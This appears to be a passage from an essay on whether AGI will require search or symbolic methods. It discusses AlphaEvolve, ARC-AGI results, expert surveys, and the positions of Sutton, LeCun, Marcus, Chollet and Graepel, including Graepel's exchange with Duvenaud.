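### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies on explicit search. It starts with a working program, and language models propose changes to it. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps promising ones as starting points for further changes. This is sampling with a checker, except that each round builds on the best earlier results.

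AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs when applied twice. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

A longer chain of thought would not easily replace this search, since often the only way to find out whether a program is faster is to run it. The need for such a test is also the method's main limitation. AlphaEvolve can improve a matrix algorithm because a computer can count multiplications, but it could not start on a legal argument or a school curriculum without a way to score it.

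### ARC-AGI-2 and what closed models hide

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The examples provide a partial check on a candidate program, because a correct program must reproduce all of them, but a program that does so can still be wrong about the new grid.

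Search outside the model worked well on these puzzles for a time. A system by Johan Land, which used language models to generate and compare many candidate solutions, scored 72.9%. OpenAI later reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Land's system used older models, so the comparison doesn't show that search had stopped helping. A fair test would add the same search to Astra, but these puzzles could show a gain of at most 5 percentage points.

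It is also unclear how well "without search" describes the newest models. Outside researchers can switch off tools, as Corrêa and colleagues did, but they can't inspect everything that happens between a question and its answer. A company could generate several chains of thought, use another network to choose one, and return only that one. In Go, by contrast, DeepMind could measure what search added by running the same network with and without it.

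R1's weights are public, so researchers can compare its gains from training with its gains from repeated attempts. Voting among 64 answers raised its AIME score by 6.9 points and took 64 times the computation, while reinforcement learning had raised R1-Zero's score by 62 points. Most of the gain therefore came from training, though this result covers only one model from 2025 on one mathematics contest. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's lead over Land's system comes from better weights and how much from repeated attempts inside the product.

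## Whether researchers think search or symbolic methods are needed

Researchers can't test a general intelligence with and without search, as DeepMind did in Go, so they have to judge from partial evidence whether AGI will need search, symbolic methods or neither. Surveys give some idea of how common each view is. The best-known advocates of each method have also made claims about what language models can't do, and results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to several of those claims.

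### What surveys have asked about method

When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, they also asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several from a list, which included these:

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
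| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Search was not on the list of approaches the experts could choose from. Logic-based systems, the closest option to symbolic AI, got about half as many votes as neural networks. Today's language models combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, but each of these got votes from fewer than 40% of the experts. The experts may still be right about AGI, but their answers gave little indication of what would work over the following ten years.

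The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a more direct question for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Marcus overstates this result in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* when he says the survey found that language models "won't get us to AGI". Most respondents thought success was unlikely, not impossible, and the question was about current approaches in general. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as scaling up. Reasoning models were very new, and a respondent could have counted reinforcement learning on chains of thought as either scaling up or a new approach.

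More than 60% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. This is the clearest sign of support for symbolic methods in any of these surveys, but it is hard to say what "half" means. For example, if a language model works on a proof for an hour and a proof checker confirms it in a second, the checker did almost none of the computing, but nobody would trust the result without it.

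In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% of 103 researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The drop from 76% may be smaller than it looks. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The poll also included 23 people who said that AGI already exists, and they presumably don't think it needs a breakthrough. If none of them do, 54 of the other 80 respondents do, or 68%. The questions also differ. Adding a known search method to a known network goes beyond scaling up, but many people wouldn't call it a fundamental breakthrough.

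### Search without human knowledge

Critics of language models often defend search and symbolic AI together. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, supports search but distrusts any knowledge that people build into a system by hand.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that researchers keep making the mistake of building what they know about a subject into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but a more general method later outperforms it by using more computation. That method was deep search in chess, search combined with learning from self-play in Go, and learning from data in speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" as computers get faster.

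The essay supports search as much as it supports training ever larger language models, which is what people often cite it for. It counts against hand-written rules, and so against much of the symbolic AI of the 1970s and 1980s, but not against a proof checker, which contains the rules of logic and no guidance on how to find a proof.

The Mathematical Olympiad results fit Sutton's pattern well, since Google DeepMind's more general model of 2025 did better than its specialized hybrids of 2024.

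In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton applied the same argument to language models. They learn from text that people wrote, so he saw them as another way of building in human knowledge. They learn to predict what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to eventually overtake language models.

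DeepSeek's R1-Zero partly supports Sutton's prediction, because it improved at mathematics by learning from its own attempts, though only after it had learned from human text. Nobody has yet built a language model that learns without human text, the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. The prediction therefore remains open, and Sutton gave no date for it.

### Planning through a learned model of the world

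Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants a system to predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he published in 2022, describes a design with two main learned parts. A world model *M* takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the next state. A cost function *C* scores how bad each predicted state is. To make a plan, the system looks for the actions *a* that lead to the lowest total cost:

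```
minimize  C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T),   where  s_t = M(s_(t−1), a_t)
```

This is search with a learned evaluation function, as in AlphaGo, except that the system must also learn the rules. MuZero already did this for games. LeCun also proposes that the model predict only the useful features of the next state. A robot pushing a cup must predict where the cup will go, but predicting every reflection on the cup's surface would waste computation.

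One of LeCun's arguments against language models is that small errors compound until a long answer is almost certain to fail. The newest models' results don't fit this well. To have even a 50% chance of producing a correct plan as long as GPT-5's, which had 1,729 steps, a model would have to make fewer than one uncorrected mistake in about 2,500 steps. Either errors have become very rare or models correct many of them in their chains of thought, and LeCun's argument doesn't account for correction.

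LeCun's constructive proposal has modest support. In June 2025 Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, where LeCun then worked, published *V-JEPA 2*, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the robot's program generated many possible sequences of actions, used the model to predict where each would lead, and kept the ones that ended closest to a picture of the goal. It then generated similar sequences and repeated the process. The program controlled robot arms in laboratories that did not appear in the model's training data. But for longer tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, so each search covered only a short part of the task.

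LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, so he, like many people in this debate, has a commercial interest in being right.

### Adding a checker, a rule system or a program

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University makes the narrower claim that language models are good at suggesting plans but bad at checking whether they work. He sees nothing in how developers train or use these models to suggest that they can do any "principled reasoning" (*Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, Communications of the ACM).

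As a remedy, he and his colleagues proposed in 2024 to put the model in a loop with outside checkers. The language model proposes a plan, and each checker tests a different requirement, such as whether every action is possible at that point in the plan, or whether the plan keeps to a budget. The checkers send back a list of faults, and the model tries again. If the checkers are sound, any plan that passes all of them is correct, however unreliable the model is. But the loop may never find a plan, and the guarantee covers only requirements that someone has written down.

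Kambhampati's group also produced the best evidence that language models relied on memory. In 2023 the group found that GPT-4 could solve about a third of a set of block-stacking problems, but hardly any after it disguised the names of the actions and objects. A system that reasoned about the structure of the problem should have done equally well on both. When the group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, a year later, it solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half the disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since done nearly as well with random names as with ordinary ones. The original result was right about the models of 2023 but doesn't describe the best models of 2026. There is still a case for checkers, because even if a model is right 99% of the time, its user can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them.

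Gary Marcus wants AI systems to use symbols for more than checking answers. In a December 2012 New Yorker article, which he quotes in his essay on flawed reasoning, he wrote that deep learning had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences" and lacked ways to represent causes. Since then, he has argued for hybrid systems that join neural networks to explicit rules and stored facts. He says his idea of AGI has always combined the strengths of people with those of machines.

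Marcus bases his more recent case partly on a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford that classifies the ways language models fail at reasoning. One of the researchers, Noah Goodman, used to work at Marcus's first company, as Marcus discloses. The review is useful to anyone who has to rely on these systems, but it can't show that hybrids would avoid the same failures. It also gives little indication of how often each failure occurs, since an error that occurs once in a thousand answers gets as much space as one that occurs in every other answer.

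It isn't always clear what evidence would count against Marcus's view. He can attribute a language model's failure without tools to its lack of symbols, and he can call the model a hybrid if it succeeds by writing and running a program. The second claim is reasonable, since a code interpreter is a symbolic system. But results do count against his view when a model completes long chains of inference without tools, as in the planning tests.

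François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, and that this requires searching for programs. He thinks deep learning is good at judging similarity, but a new problem may call for a combination of steps unlike any in the training data. He therefore argues that a system should assemble small programs until one fits all the examples. The number of possible programs grows too quickly to try them all, so he wants a neural network to suggest which ones to try, as AlphaGo's network did with moves.

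OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, and Chollet called it a breakthrough. He speculated that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, each of which worked like a program in plain language, guided by some evaluator. OpenAI's Nat McAleese described the earlier model o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from more of the same training. Chollet's explanation would confirm that these puzzles need program search, but McAleese's implies that more deep learning was enough to solve puzzles Chollet had designed to expose its limits.

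### The view that training is enough

Noam Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 after building the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. In a 2024 talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Despite this evidence for search, the OpenAI reasoning models he helped develop learn through reinforcement learning to use extra computation in their chains of thought, and don't depend on a poker-style search program.

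People who think this is enough can accept that reasoning involves trying out alternatives. They can say that a network learns to do so when training rewards the results, just as R1-Zero began to check its work and go back after mistakes. They can also argue that, unlike an outside search, a chain of thought can start on a problem before anyone has defined its states and moves.

Their position implies that longer training and more inference-time compute should keep producing gains on harder problems, without a new kind of system. Results in mathematics have supported this so far. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that the results OpenAI released in October 2026 included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, with the model using an average of three hours of "Pro-level" computing per question.

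Those results are weaker evidence against search than they appear. OpenAI has said its earlier GPT-5 Pro used parallel computation when answering, so three hours at this level may include many separate attempts and some way of choosing among them. Answers are also unusually easy to check in mathematics, so good results in mathematics don't show that the same training would work for medicine or company strategy.

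Google DeepMind (2026) says that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques it developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero to "think and reason". Those programs used both reinforcement learning and tree search, and Google DeepMind doesn't specify which of these Gemini uses.

### Graepel and Duvenaud

In early October 2026, Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, published "Don't be fooled—LLMs don't reason" in MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists it among the magazine's most popular stories that month. Sina's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) describes the article and the argument that followed on X.

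Graepel credits AlphaGo's Move 37 to search, though people often describe it as a flash of machine intuition. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. AlphaGo had both, but in his view a language model is a very highly trained System 1. He thinks a chain of thought only lets the model run longer before it answers, because it produces every intermediate step by the same next-token prediction.

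He makes three complaints about language models:

- They keep no explicit record of which hypotheses they are considering, how confident they are in each, and what is still unknown. Nobody can inspect such a record or correct it as evidence comes in.
- They don't separate what they know from how they reason, because both are mixed together in the network's weights.
- They often make up their explanations afterwards, having reached the answer by another route.

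LeCun praised the article, adding that real reasoning has to involve search and that language models can't do it. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, objected that all three complaints are also true of people, since nobody can inspect a person's beliefs, a brain doesn't store knowledge separately from reasoning, and people invent reasons after the fact. He asked whether, by this standard, he himself could reason.

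Graepel answered that Duvenaud doesn't reason well on his own either, but would do much better with pen and paper, and would become an excellent reasoner if he also followed the scientific method strictly. Graepel said the process needs structure because anyone who just follows a stream of thought will fall into biases. Duvenaud replied that giving language models similar tools should then be enough for real reasoning, and asked whether Graepel planned to do that.

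Duvenaud made the stronger argument in this exchange. Graepel's answer changes the claim from "language models can't reason" to "nothing reasons well without external structure", and a language model can be part of a structured system as easily as a person can. Another participant pointed out that pen and paper only extend a person's working memory, so they can't give the ability to reason to someone who lacks it. However, writing things down also leaves a record that others can inspect, which was Graepel's first requirement.

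Two weeks later Graepel announced his company, Metis Reasoning, and in describing it he came close to answering yes to Duvenaud's question. Butcher (2026) reports in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* that Metis combines neural networks, which interpret language and images, with explicit knowledge and structured reasoning. Graepel accepts that this is broadly neuro-symbolic and calls it "a generalisation of AlphaGo".

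His proposed system would keep a record of what is confirmed, doubtful or ruled out, and which questions remain open, instead of a tree of moves. Reasoning would be a series of actions that change this record, such as drawing a conclusion, breaking up a problem or choosing the next experiment. A language model could propose the actions. A separate judge would rate each one by how much uncertainty it removed, and would allow a belief to change only where the evidence supported it.

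Entropy is a standard way to measure uncertainty of this kind. If a system gives a probability *p* to one of two possible diagnoses, its uncertainty in bits is

```
H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)
```

When the two diagnoses are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A test that is right 90% of the time, whichever diagnosis is true, would reduce it to 0.47 bits, while one that is right 70% of the time would reduce it only to 0.88 bits, so the system should prefer the first test if they cost the same. But if the system is wrongly 99% sure of one diagnosis, it calculates that only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, and almost no test will seem worth doing. Extra search was of little help to KataGo for a similar reason, because it was wrongly confident in its ring of stones.

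KataGo also shows the limits of an inspectable record. Anyone could print its search tree and see that it rated the stones as safe, but the tree would not explain why, because the reason lay in the weights of a neural network. The same was true of AlphaGo, so it only half qualifies as a reasoner by Graepel's second complaint. A system that uses a language model to judge whether evidence supports a claim will have the same problem at that step.

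His third complaint has more experimental support. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps in reasoning models' chains of thought had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Deleting half of these steps made hardly any difference. This is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. It is weaker evidence that no reasoning took place, because most of the positions a chess program examines don't affect its choice of move either, although a programmer can find out exactly which ones did.

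ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？* summarizes Graepel's article with an emphasis on high-risk fields such as medicine and science, where people need to verify how an AI reached its conclusion. This need for verification may be the strongest part of his case, but it concerns trust, while the definitions of AGI used in forecasts concern performance. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition even if nobody could audit any of its decisions. Scaling could therefore produce AGI even if Graepel is right that it "will never give you an auditable reasoning trace".

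Graepel also argued from performance when another critic said that language models were already too good for his argument to matter. He asked whether they were reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that the models did not yet meet these standards, but blamed current reinforcement learning rather than the models' design. They disagreed about whether better training would fix the problem, and each could cite the same failures in support.

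Metis has not published any independent benchmarks. Graepel says it has a prototype that can reason about doctoral-level science, and that outsiders will be able to test a sturdier version within three to six months. He was reportedly raising a large investment round. He thinks systems like his could eventually replace all existing AI.

### Whether supporters of search expect AGI later

None of the surveys above has published results that test whether people who think something is missing expect a longer wait. Müller and Bostrom asked about both dates and methods, but reported the answers separately. The AAAI report includes answers on scaling but no dates. The Cybernews poll published both kinds of answer, but only as totals for all 103 respondents.

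Those totals fit almost any relationship between the two views. In round numbers, 54 people said that AGI needs a breakthrough, and 68 said that it already exists or will arrive within five years. The table shows three ways in which the answers could overlap:

| If the link between the two views is | Expect AGI within five years, of the 54 who say it needs a breakthrough | Expect AGI within five years, of the other 49 |
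|---|---|---|
| As strong as possible, with later dates for the 54 | 19 (35%) | 49 (100%) |
| Absent | 36 (67%) | 32 (65%) |
| As strong as possible, with earlier dates for the 54 | 54 (100%) | 14 (29%) |

Most people would guess something closer to the first row than to the third, but Cybernews would have to publish the individual answers to show what is correct.

A researcher can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect AGI soon. Suppose she gives scaling alone a 30% chance of producing it within ten years. In the AAAI survey, she would probably have answered "unlikely". But she thinks that if scaling fails, there is a 40% chance that someone will add the missing method within the same ten years. Her overall chance is 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%, so her median date is less than ten years away.

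Some well-known forecasters separate the two questions. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029 even though he thinks AI still lacks important abilities. Ege Erdil expects AGI to take decades, but his distrust of benchmarks is not an argument for search or symbolic methods.
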